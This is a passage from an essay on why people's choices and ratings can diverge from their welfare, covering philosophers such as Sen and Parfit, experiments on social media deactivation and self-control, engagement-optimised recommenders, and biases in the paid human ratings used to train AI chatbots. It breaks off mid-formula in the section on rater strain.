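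Erna's choices become consistent if the options are described more finely. At one dinner she is choosing between "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking nothing", and "taking one of two pieces" at another dinner is a different option. This description is reasonable, but it requires someone who already understands manners. Nothing in the list of foods indicates that being last matters and that being on the left of the bowl doesn't. If the learner may redescribe options without limit, it can treat every option on every menu as unique. Choices then never conflict, but a choice on one menu is no longer evidence about choices on another.

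Menus affect choices in other ways too. The same encyclopedia entry describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor still likes tea just as much, but has learned something about the friend. An option can also matter because a person can refuse it. Fasting, another of Sen's examples, requires having food that one could eat.

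### Sacrifices and strangers

Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want with full information. If they are right, acting on a commitment does not make the chooser worse off. Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that this view makes self-sacrifice impossible. In a sacrifice, a person acts voluntarily, knows what they are giving up, and has another option that would be better for them. But people who act voluntarily and with full knowledge do what they most want, all things considered. If getting what they most want is also what is best for them, no other option could be better. The view therefore implies that a soldier who dives on a grenade to save his friends does what is best for himself. Overvold concluded that the definition of welfare must be wrong, since people do sacrifice themselves.

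His own proposal was to count only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed. This excludes my desire for famine to end, because famine could end without me. The proposal seems too generous because it counts the soldier's wish that *he* should save his friends, which requires his existence. It also seems too strict because it excludes a mother's wish for her daughter to recover, and few mothers would agree that the recovery makes no difference to how their own lives go. Separating the desires that bear on welfare from the rest is hard even with a full description of the person's mind, and a preference learner usually has only a record of clicks.

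An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows the same problem without any sacrifice. You meet a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, and you strongly want the stranger to be cured. You never meet again, and you forget the conversation. Years later, the stranger is cured without your knowing. Your desire has been fulfilled, but Parfit found it implausible that this makes your life go better. If you had given money toward the cure, the donation would be good evidence of what you cared about but poor evidence of anything that happened to you.

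These examples also show the limits of a popular remedy, which is to replace people's actual preferences with the ones they would have after calm, well-informed reflection. Reflection may correct mistakes, but it need not make people prefer what is best for themselves. The soldier already understood what the grenade would do, and more information about the stranger might only have made you want the cure more.

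### Pressure and adaptation

Pressure can affect choices in two ways, with different consequences for a preference learner. A robber who demands your wallet changes your options. Handing it over is then better for you than refusing, so your choice is good evidence of which option is better, but not that you like being robbed. An authority can change what you do without making either option better for you, so your choice may not show which one is better.

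In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and stuttering. A Bradley-Terry learner that treated this as 26 choices for continuing and 14 for stopping would score continuing higher by ln(26/14), or about 0.6. Some participants may have suspected a trick, but the visible distress of many who obeyed makes it hard to believe that they were pursuing their own welfare, or anything else they valued much.

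Obedience in data labelling is milder and usually useful. OpenAI's contractors were following instructions when they put helpfulness first at one stage and truthfulness first at another. Their choices are evidence of how they understood those instructions, which is what a developer needs when training a model to follow a policy the developer has written.

Poor options can also change what people want, so that they choose freely and sincerely, but according to preferences their circumstances produced. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used as his model the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation, in which people unknowingly come to place less value on what they cannot have. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. Elster used the idea to criticize utilitarianism.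 If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him does not count as a loss in a calculation based on his wants.

Martha Nussbaum illustrated the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000) with cases from her work in India. One woman, Jayamma, had carried bricks at a kiln for decades, for less pay than the men and with no prospect of promotion, and she accepted this as how things were. Nussbaum also described malnourished women in a desert area who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with, and then they demanded better. A learner that recorded their choices before the programme would have found little demand for clean water.

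Not every preference formed under hardship should be dismissed. People who lose the use of their legs often take up new ambitions and live well by them. A woman who accepts a bad bargain may see exactly how bad it is and have nothing better available, in which case her preferences have not adapted. Resignation, adaptation and real contentment all produce the same record of choices. Asking people how happy they are doesn't settle the matter either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such measures can fail to register what is wrong with arrangements in which people are happy despite oppression. Better evidence would come from watching what people choose if their options improve.

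### Choosing in order to steer an algorithm

A system that learns from people's choices gives them a new reason to choose, which is to influence what it learns. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) point out in *Recommending to Strategic Users* that many recommender systems are built on the assumption that people consume the content they like "with no other considerations in mind". Their large online survey found that users also choose content to influence later recommendations.

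Suppose a viewer would enjoy a gossip clip at 2 and a documentary at 1, but expects that watching the clip will fill their feed with gossip for a week, which they value at −3. The clip's decision score is −1 and the documentary's is 1, so the viewer picks the documentary 88% of the time. A learner would infer that the documentary is more enjoyable by 2, when it is less enjoyable by 1. The result may still suit this viewer, who wanted less gossip in their feed. But the score becomes a problem when the system uses it for another purpose, such as predicting what similar viewers would enjoy tonight.

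This behaviour appears to be common. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment that gave participants different information about how an algorithm worked and whether it would personalise their recommendations. Participants behaved differently depending on what they were told, including older people, who might be expected to be naive about algorithms. Around 47% clearly described doing this in daily life, 28% said they did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. Some wanted to help the algorithm, and others wanted to hide things from it.

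People also choose what to engage with for the sake of others. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content or avoided it to affect other people's feeds. One recalled a woman on TikTok who was raising money and asked viewers to help her video spread. Another ignored something, hoping the platform would show it to fewer people. A sample of 100 can't establish how common this is, and respondents may have made themselves look better than they are. But a click made to help a fundraiser is a small commitment in Sen's sense, and the platform will probably record it as enjoyment.

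In steering, unlike the other cases, the learner's own rule creates the motive. Haupt and colleagues model it as a game. The system commits to a recommendation policy, users choose content in an early phase knowing that the system is tracking their choices, and the system then recommends content based on those choices. In equilibrium, users exaggerate how much they differ from people with other tastes. Those with minority tastes may avoid popular content they like, for fear that the system will stop recommending the other things they like. One remedy is to tell users that watching universally popular content will not affect their recommendations. In the example above, a credible promise like this about the gossip clip would remove the penalty of 3, and the viewer would pick the clip 73% of the time, the rate that matches their enjoyment.

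### Using a platform while wishing it away

The strongest experimental evidence in this area concerns TikTok and Instagram. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 American college students and separated the value of using a platform that already exists from the value of having the platform exist at all. Ordinary demand data do not distinguish the two.

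The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. An offer would later be drawn at random and made only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a good offer, and one who asked for too little could end up leaving for less than staying was worth to them. Next, the students named a price for leaving if all the other participating students at their university were also asked to leave. Finally, they stated what they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants on their campus to leave, themselves included. According to the team's 2023 working paper, the students were told that this mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at their university signed up.

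The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages for current users:

| Four-week valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants also receive a request | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on having access to the platform when everyone else stayed on it, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence on their campus. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason these users gave for staying, cited by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

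The averages are consistent when measured against a campus without TikTok. If that campus is worth $0 to the average user, a campus with TikTok is worth −$24 to them while they are on it. Leaving alone would cost them another $55, so being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is worth about −$79. Using the app is the better of these two bad options, so the students choose correctly.

A preference learner could therefore get every comparison right and still misjudge the platform. Choices reveal only the differences in value between available options, and no individual student can choose a campus without TikTok. The error comes from assuming that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, so that the gap between using and not using it equals its whole benefit. Bursztyn and colleagues stress that people can fall into this trap without lacking self-control, even when their expectations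 are entirely rational.

There are reasons to be cautious about these estimates. Answers to the direct survey questions only loosely matched the money valuations. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, though 60% valued it negatively. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, which was more than the share who valued it negatively. Some students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. On average they put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so doubt probably made the estimates not negative enough. College students may also be unusually exposed to peer pressure.

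A student might also pay to rid the campus of TikTok because they think it is bad for their friends, in which case the $24 partly reflects what Sen calls commitment. When the researchers ran the same design on map apps, the valuation stayed positive, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. A general dislike of technology or an artefact of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the TikTok result. The comparison can't rule out a moral objection to social media in particular, although the answers about missing out suggest that private discomfort explains much of the result.

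### Putting every motive into the utility function

The standard reply from economists is that Erna's utility function can include manners if she cares about them, and the soldier's can include his friends, so both are maximising utility like everyone else. This approach has merits. An economist can predict charitable donations from how they respond to income and tax relief, without knowing the donors' motives. No outsider has to presume to decide which of a person's concerns are really theirs. The theory can also still be proved wrong, because people may be inconsistent. Sen granted this last point to Paul Samuelson, and added that the consistency requirement has surprising power.

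If "utility" is a number assigned to whatever a person consistently chooses, then an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, in what Sen called "this enchanted world of definitions". He called this definitional egoism, and noted that Joseph Butler was already preaching against it in the 1720s. The definition alone provides no evidence that any of the three is pursuing their own good. Sen thought that it presumes too much, because personal welfare may be only one of several considerations behind a choice, and also too little, because it ignores evidence other than choice, such as what people say when asked.

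If a preference learner's payoff r means whatever score best explains the choices, then r = s and b = 0 in every case. The unbiased-payoff assumption is then true by definition, so no observation could count against it. But the less accurate medical answer that users picked for its warmth then counts as the better answer, and so does an answer they picked because it was on the left. A developer who defines payoff this way therefore can't claim that the chatbot has learned what is good for its users.

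A defensible version of the reply lets r include commitments while still allowing that people can choose against it. The payoff is then everything the person cares about, and their explanations, regrets and behaviour in other settings are all evidence of what that is. Someone who obeyed Milgram's experimenter and was appalled at himself chose against this broader payoff too. But the broader payoff can't also serve as a measure of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry similarly doubts that preferences in general can be tied strongly to both choice and welfare.

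AI developers inherited this ambiguity along with the method. The ambiguity remains in direct preference optimisation, a newer technique, because, as Smart and colleagues observe, it still trains on preference data even though it dispenses with the reward model.

### When preferences are evidence of welfare

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), and in earlier work with Michael McPherson, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, taking in everything that matters to them. Satisfying a preference does not in itself make the person better off. But preferences can be evidence of what would make someone better off if that person is self-interested in the matter, well informed about it, and a good judge of what is good for them.

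People meet these conditions to different degrees. A regular customer choosing lunch meets all three fairly well, so the order is decent evidence of what they will enjoy. The soldier with the grenade fails only the self-interest condition. Other people fail the information or judgement condition through ignorance, habit or temptation, even when they are thinking only of themselves. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT were choosing for other people, so their clicks could at best be evidence of what they believed would serve those people.

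A critic may ask how anyone can tell that people are good judges of their own welfare without first having a theory of what welfare is. Hausman replies that common knowledge can answer much of this. We know without any theory that pain and loneliness are usually bad for people, and that most adults know more about their own tastes in food than a government ministry does. This seems right for clear cases but is of limited help in close ones, such as whether an evening with a chatbot companion left someone better off. His account rightly requires anyone who infers welfare from choices to give some reason to think that the three conditions hold for those people and those choices.

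### What a learner may do with a commitment

If a woman gives a tenth of her income to famine relief, an assistant that manages her money for her should learn this and set the tenth aside. It would serve her badly if it cancelled the payments because she would enjoy a holiday more. Her commitment is part of the payoff the assistant is meant to pursue, and her donations are good evidence of it.

Suppose the system is meant to make her better off and assumes that whatever she chooses benefits her. Because she regularly gives money away rather than keeping it, the system infers that appeals for money are among the most beneficial things it could show her. It shows her more of them, and its owners can report that her welfare is improving as her savings shrink. A system that isolated her welfare perfectly but pursued nothing else would have the opposite fault, because it would steer her away from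 giving. Her donations do make her worse off, but that doesn't entitle anyone to talk her out of them.

An assistant may be right to learn a commitment but learn it in the wrong form. If a vegetarian picks the meatless dish in all 50 comparisons, the estimated log odds in its favour are infinite, and practical methods shrink such estimates to something finite. One common correction adds half a win to each side, which gives ln(50.5/0.5), or about 4.6. The assistant then treats the rule against meat as a finite preference, which a steak dinner with enough other attractions will outweigh. The vegetarian never agreed to any such trade, so the assistant would do better to ask whether the rule has exceptions.

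Commitments cause a different problem when a system adds up payoffs across people. Suppose only one course of treatment is available, and it would benefit Anna by 5 or Ben by 4. Ben has six friends, each of whom values his recovery at 0.5. If the system counts everything that everyone cares about, Ben's total is 7 and he gets the treatment because he is popular. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of counting in the 1970s because counting preferences about what other people should receive gives some people's interests extra weight. The objection also applies to ill will, since enemies who wanted Ben to go untreated would lower his total. The friends' concern for Ben may be sincere, and an assistant working for any one of them should take that friend's concern seriously, but a system dividing benefits between Anna and Ben has good reason to leave it out.

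## Choosing against one's own welfare by mistake, temptation or habit

People who are thinking only of themselves also make choices that leave them worse off. A man who wants an early night may open a video app for five minutes, close it at one in the morning, and do the same most nights. No promise or concern for anyone else explains the lost sleep, so in the formula s = w + c + b, the term c is zero and b must account for it. The extra videos served neither his welfare nor anything else he cared about, so b is a choice bias whether the learner is trying to recover his welfare alone or everything he cares about.

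### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility, which corresponds to the decision score s, is the weight an outcome has in a person's decision, which an observer infers from choices. Experienced utility, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word, is how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through.

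Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the left gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. After a thousand breakfasts, a Bradley-Terry learner would estimate very precisely that the toasters are equally good.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The extra half minute was still unpleasant, and everyone pulled their hand out as soon as they could. But when they could choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. A learner would score the long trial above the short one by ln(22/10), or about 0.8, although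 it contained the same pain plus more.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its end, and they almost ignore how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients in Toronto, that average correlated 0.67 with their later rating of the procedure, while the procedure's length correlated only 0.03. Since people can only learn from the experiences they remember, repetition may not correct the error. In a version with unpleasant noises, the preference for the longer noise persisted through ten decisions. But when people saw descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, they almost always chose the short one, so the mistake depends on how people learn about the options.

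On many accounts, welfare includes more than experienced utility. Kahneman and colleagues use experienced utility only where pleasure and pain are the right standard, which is a separate value judgement. That standard seems fair for choices about cold water or toasters, but much less fair for the choice to have children.

### Six ways to miss

The simplest way people choose against their own welfare is by acting on a false belief. Many smokers switched to "light" cigarettes because they thought these were safer. Smoking machines measured less tar because small holes in the filter let in air. But smokers inhaled more deeply or covered the holes with their fingers, and the expected health benefit did not appear. Each purchase made sense given what the buyer believed. A learner with all the sales data would have inferred that light cigarettes were better for people.

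Someone can also know all the facts about an option and still be wrong about how it will feel. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Workers who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often, although their hunger that day did not affect how hungry they would be a week later. Economists call this error projection bias, because people project their present state onto the future.

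Inattention matters most when something happens by default. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of those employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of people hired the year before, who had to opt in. A learner would infer that joining has a payoff 1.8 higher than not joining for the first group, and that the two payoffs are about equal for the second. At most one of these estimates can be right for the typical employee, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

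People with present bias give extra weight to immediate outcomes. In the standard model, which David Laibson popularised in 1997, a person multiplies the value of everything after the present moment by a fixed fraction. Suppose the fraction is 0.6, and an extra hour of video is worth 3 tonight but causes tiredness worth −4 tomorrow. The hour's true payoff is −1. At eleven at night its decision score is 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, so the person watches 65% of the time. If they had to decide a day ahead, both the pleasure and the tiredness would be in the future, the score would be 0.6 × (3 − 4) = −0.6, and they would watch 35% of the time. Choices made in advance correctly rank not watching above watching here, though they understate the difference, but a video app mostly records choices made at the time of watching.

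Habit makes past use a cause of present use. Each evening of scrolling makes scrolling a little more attractive the next evening, so a learner that treats heavy use as a sign of strong liking may be measuring how much the person scrolled last month. If the learner's own recommendations started the habit, it is partly measuring their effect. Habits are mistakes when people don't foresee them, but Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed in 1988 that a person who foresees a habit can rationally decide to form it.

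The last mechanism is wanting without liking. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. He judged liking in rats by their faces, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Electrically stimulating one brain region made rats eat more without any sign that they enjoyed the food more. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs sensitise the wanting system, so that an addict increasingly craves a drug without enjoying it more. Choices follow wanting, so a learner would score the drug higher as the addiction got worse. The evidence that wanting can grow without liking is much stronger for drugs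 than for phone apps.

### How often people choose what they expect to make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed only 6. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time.

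When the answers disagreed, they usually disagreed in the same direction. In the Denver sample, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% gave the reverse answers. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting which option would make them happier. Agreement also varied with what was at stake. Only 5% of students with a view gave conflicting answers about an apple and an orange, compared with 38% about whether to follow their interests or a more practical career.

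Only 7% of the students said that any such conflict in their answers was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret it. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain choices even after accounting for expected happiness. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably c, the other things people care about, rather than b. But Benjamin and colleagues also asked many participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from the one they thought they would choose. Temptation plausibly explains at least some of these differences.

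The 83% figure doesn't measure whether people predict their feelings correctly. Someone who takes the higher-paid job because they wrongly expect it to make them happier counts as agreement. The survey method also affected the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it. The gap was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people answered each.

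### Paying people to leave Facebook

To find out how people feel after a choice, researchers have to change what people do and then ask them how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,844 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Of these users, 58% would accept less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen part of that group to deactivate and let the rest keep using Facebook.

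Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their overall well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move the median person to about the 54th percentile if well-being follows a bell curve. But their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations.

The experiment directly tested whether people had misjudged life without Facebook. Participants named a price for staying away in a second month, once before the first month off and once after it. The control group did the same, so the team could subtract any change due to time alone. A month away lowered the price by 13%. If people had known in advance what the month would be like, it should not have changed their price. Several weeks later, those who had left were using the Facebook app 23% less than the control group, which fits either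 a weakened habit or a discovery that they were happier than expected without it. In an earlier experiment that the team cites, participants predicted that 20 minutes on Facebook would make them feel better, but it made them feel worse.

Even after the 13% fall, participants still wanted most of their original price to give up Facebook. They had initially asked for an average of $180 to leave for a month, with a median of $100. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Facebook's value to participants fell by only $14 to $18 after the month away, and they told the researchers that they had missed it. The working paper concluded that any such misjudgement was probably minor compared with the benefit people get from Facebook. The abstract of the version that Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues published in 2020 gives more weight to the possible misjudgement and warns that standard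 measures may overstate that benefit.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study and found smaller effects. It reports two experiments run before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of each group to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant by the team's own threshold after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

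Participants who left Facebook spent most of the time this freed up on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok or a news app more than with offline activities, and the effect could be small because those apps are about as good or as bad as Instagram. The averages may also hide larger effects in some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 seemed to gain more from leaving Instagram, and people over 35 from leaving Facebook, although the team had not planned these comparisons. Both this study and the earlier one excluded people who wanted a high payment to leave, who may be those who benefit most from the platforms or those most hooked on them.

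If the $100 price for leaving measures happiness, it is hard to explain why leaving would make people even slightly happier. Part of the price could reflect news, contacts and other things that people value for reasons besides their mood, and part could compensate for being absent while friends remain, as in the TikTok study. The rest would be choice bias. These experiments don't divide the price into those parts.

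### The share of use due to self-control problems

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to estimate how much of people's social media use they would prefer to avoid. Their 2020 experiment, summarised in Brookings' *Digital addiction* (2026), tested two interventions with roughly 2,000 American adults. The first paid people for a limited period to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit. The second let people limit their own future screen time, which also reduced use substantially. A person whose choices in the moment always matched their plans would have no reason to set a limit.

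The researchers then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes for someone who spends two hours a day. Participants who received the payments or limits also reported losing less sleep and procrastinating less on their phones, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

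The 31% estimate depends on the model and on the assumption that people's plans are a better guide to their good than their behavior. By that estimate, about two thirds of use would remain if people had no self-control problems, so a learner that treated all use as a mistake would be wrong more often than one that treated it all as sincere.

### Two selves and one user

A platform that wants to help its users still has to distinguish the viewing they value from the viewing they do out of temptation or habit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this problem to that of a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may hope that someone will take the bowl away.

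In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and wants to leave once the videos stop being worth watching. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video. If that video appeals to it, the next one starts before the reflective self can do anything.

Let v be the average value of a video to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q, so on average the first 1/(1 − q) videos are worth watching. After that point videos are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self carries on with probability p each time, which adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. This gives

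expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self opens the app only if the expected value is at least zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness, meaning how strongly one video makes people want one more. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
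| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The platform sees only the number of videos watched. The last two rows both have 15, but the user gains 7.5 in one case and nothing in the other. If the platform can change only how moreish its content is, it will keep raising p until viewing stops increasing. That happens when the user's value reaches zero, so the content that maximises viewing always leaves the user with nothing. If p goes any higher, the user stops opening the app, and the platform would suddenly lose its most engaged user after a long run of apparent improvements.

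Moreish content can benefit the user in this model. Suppose more moreish videos are also better, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, viewing rises from 10 to 11 videos and the user's value rises from 5 to 6. As p rises further, viewing grows to nearly 19 videos while the user's value falls to zero. Viewing figures alone therefore don't show when more viewing starts to make the user worse off.

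The platform in this model aims only to make users better off, but it fails because it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users. This implies that removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem. The model shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self is right. Someone who plans every evening around self-improvement and regrets every film they enjoyed may be better off acting on impulse.

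### The inversion problem

The same difficulty arises for any system that predicts behaviour well. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. The maker earns money by selling the appliance, so it has no reason to encourage snacking. But if the owner eats biscuits absent-mindedly every night, the pantry learns to predict this and orders more biscuits, which the owner also eats, making the predictions look even better.

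The inversion in the title means working backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it. Predicting the next biscuit doesn't require that step, so the pantry system can predict equally well for someone who loves biscuits and for someone who wishes they weren't there. A standard accuracy test compares predictions with what the person did, so a system that learns the bias scores better than one that leaves it out.

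Experts' decisions raise the same problem. *The Inversion Problem* gives the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. Its makers want the judgements the radiologist would make on reflection, but they train it on diagnoses made in the moment, when the radiologist may be tired or making a systematic error. An algorithm that reproduces those diagnoses more closely also reproduces more of the errors.

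### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a real ranking system had this problem. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The users then saw both sets shuffled together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

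Twitter's own randomised tests had already shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a time-ordered feed did. But users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the time-ordered feed, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Those political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier than the ones in the time-ordered feed, and they made readers feel angrier. An angry reply to a tweet gives the algorithm a strong signal to show the user more like it.

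The team also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest out of the twenty or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more comfortable but no fairer.

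These results come from a single point in time and a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The third feed also drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The small overall preference for the algorithm's tweets is evidence against the strongest criticism of engagement ranking, because for most subjects the algorithm's selection was at least as good as a chronological feed.

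### Whether self-reports are a better measure

All of this evidence of mistakes relies on comparing people's choices with something else, usually what they say about their feelings or wishes. A defender of revealed preference can reply that saying something commits a person to nothing, and that someone who pays to keep Facebook has given better evidence than someone who ticks a box marked "often depressed". Participants in the deactivation studies also knew they were in an experiment about leaving a platform, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

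Faulty memory can also distort self-reports. In the cold-water experiment, people chose the longer trial because they remembered it as less bad, so a survey taken afterwards would have contained the same mistake. Only the pain ratings they recorded on a meter from moment to moment revealed it. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found clear improvements in surveys that asked people to look back. When they asked people how they felt in brief daily text messages, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

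Choices can be better evidence than self-reported happiness when people care about more than their mood. A student may pick a demanding career without expecting it to make them happier, so a question about happiness would miss much of their reason. But the act of choosing can also distort the evidence. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would like to receive a whole sum of money but feels obliged to share it equally when the decision is hers. Asking her whether she would rather have someone else decide to give her everything doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for that choice too. The paper proposes using self-reports to describe the mental states each option produces, and choices to find out how people rank those states.

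## What people's ratings of AI answers reward

Clicking on the better of two chatbot answers is partly a choice and partly a self-report. The person picks one option over another, as a shopper does, but has already read both answers and may never have to act on either. Some of these clicks come from paid raters, who follow a company's rules to judge what would serve someone else. Others come from ordinary users, who judge answers to their own questions by whatever standard they like.

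### Paid raters

AI companies often hire raters as contractors or crowdworkers through outside vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write that the labels depend on how a company selects, trains and tests its workers, what feedback and pay they get, and how it designs the task. Instructions also affect the labels. OpenAI, for example, told its contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data and truthfulness first when evaluating models. A dataset published without its instructions therefore lacks information readers need to interpret the labels.

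Little is public about what raters earn for comparing answers. Press reports describe low pay, insecure contracts and heavy workloads across data work, with the most detail on people who label harmful content. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers doing such labelling for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid the vendor $12.50.

How raters are paid affects their labels, because checking an answer takes time and a rater paid per comparison loses money by doing it. Suppose answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but well laid out. Raters who check the facts choose A 90% of the time, and raters who only skim choose it 40% of the time. If a quarter of the raters check, A wins 52.5% of comparisons. If only a tenth check, A wins 45%, and a learner scores the wrong answer higher. The break-even point is one rater in five. Some raters may also be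 unable to check an answer even if they have time, such as a rater with no medical training who spends an hour on a question about drug doses.

Developers usually judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of the training data agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its own researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if each independently picked the more popular answer 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73.

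But raters can agree because they share a bias. If every rater in the example above skims and picks B 60% of the time, two raters agree 52% of the time. If a more attractive layout leads them to pick B 90% of the time, agreement rises to 82% while the labels get worse. A company that drops raters who disagree with the majority would then drop the few who checked the answers.

### Raters under strain

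Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' state of mind could produce a shared bias of this kind. Some raters spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or self-harm, in the comparisons or in other labelling work for the same vendor. The hypothesis is that sustained strain may lead these raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

Let p₀ be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers the comforting answer, f the share of labels that strained raters produce, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. Across all labels,

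P(comforting answer wins) = p₀ + fδ

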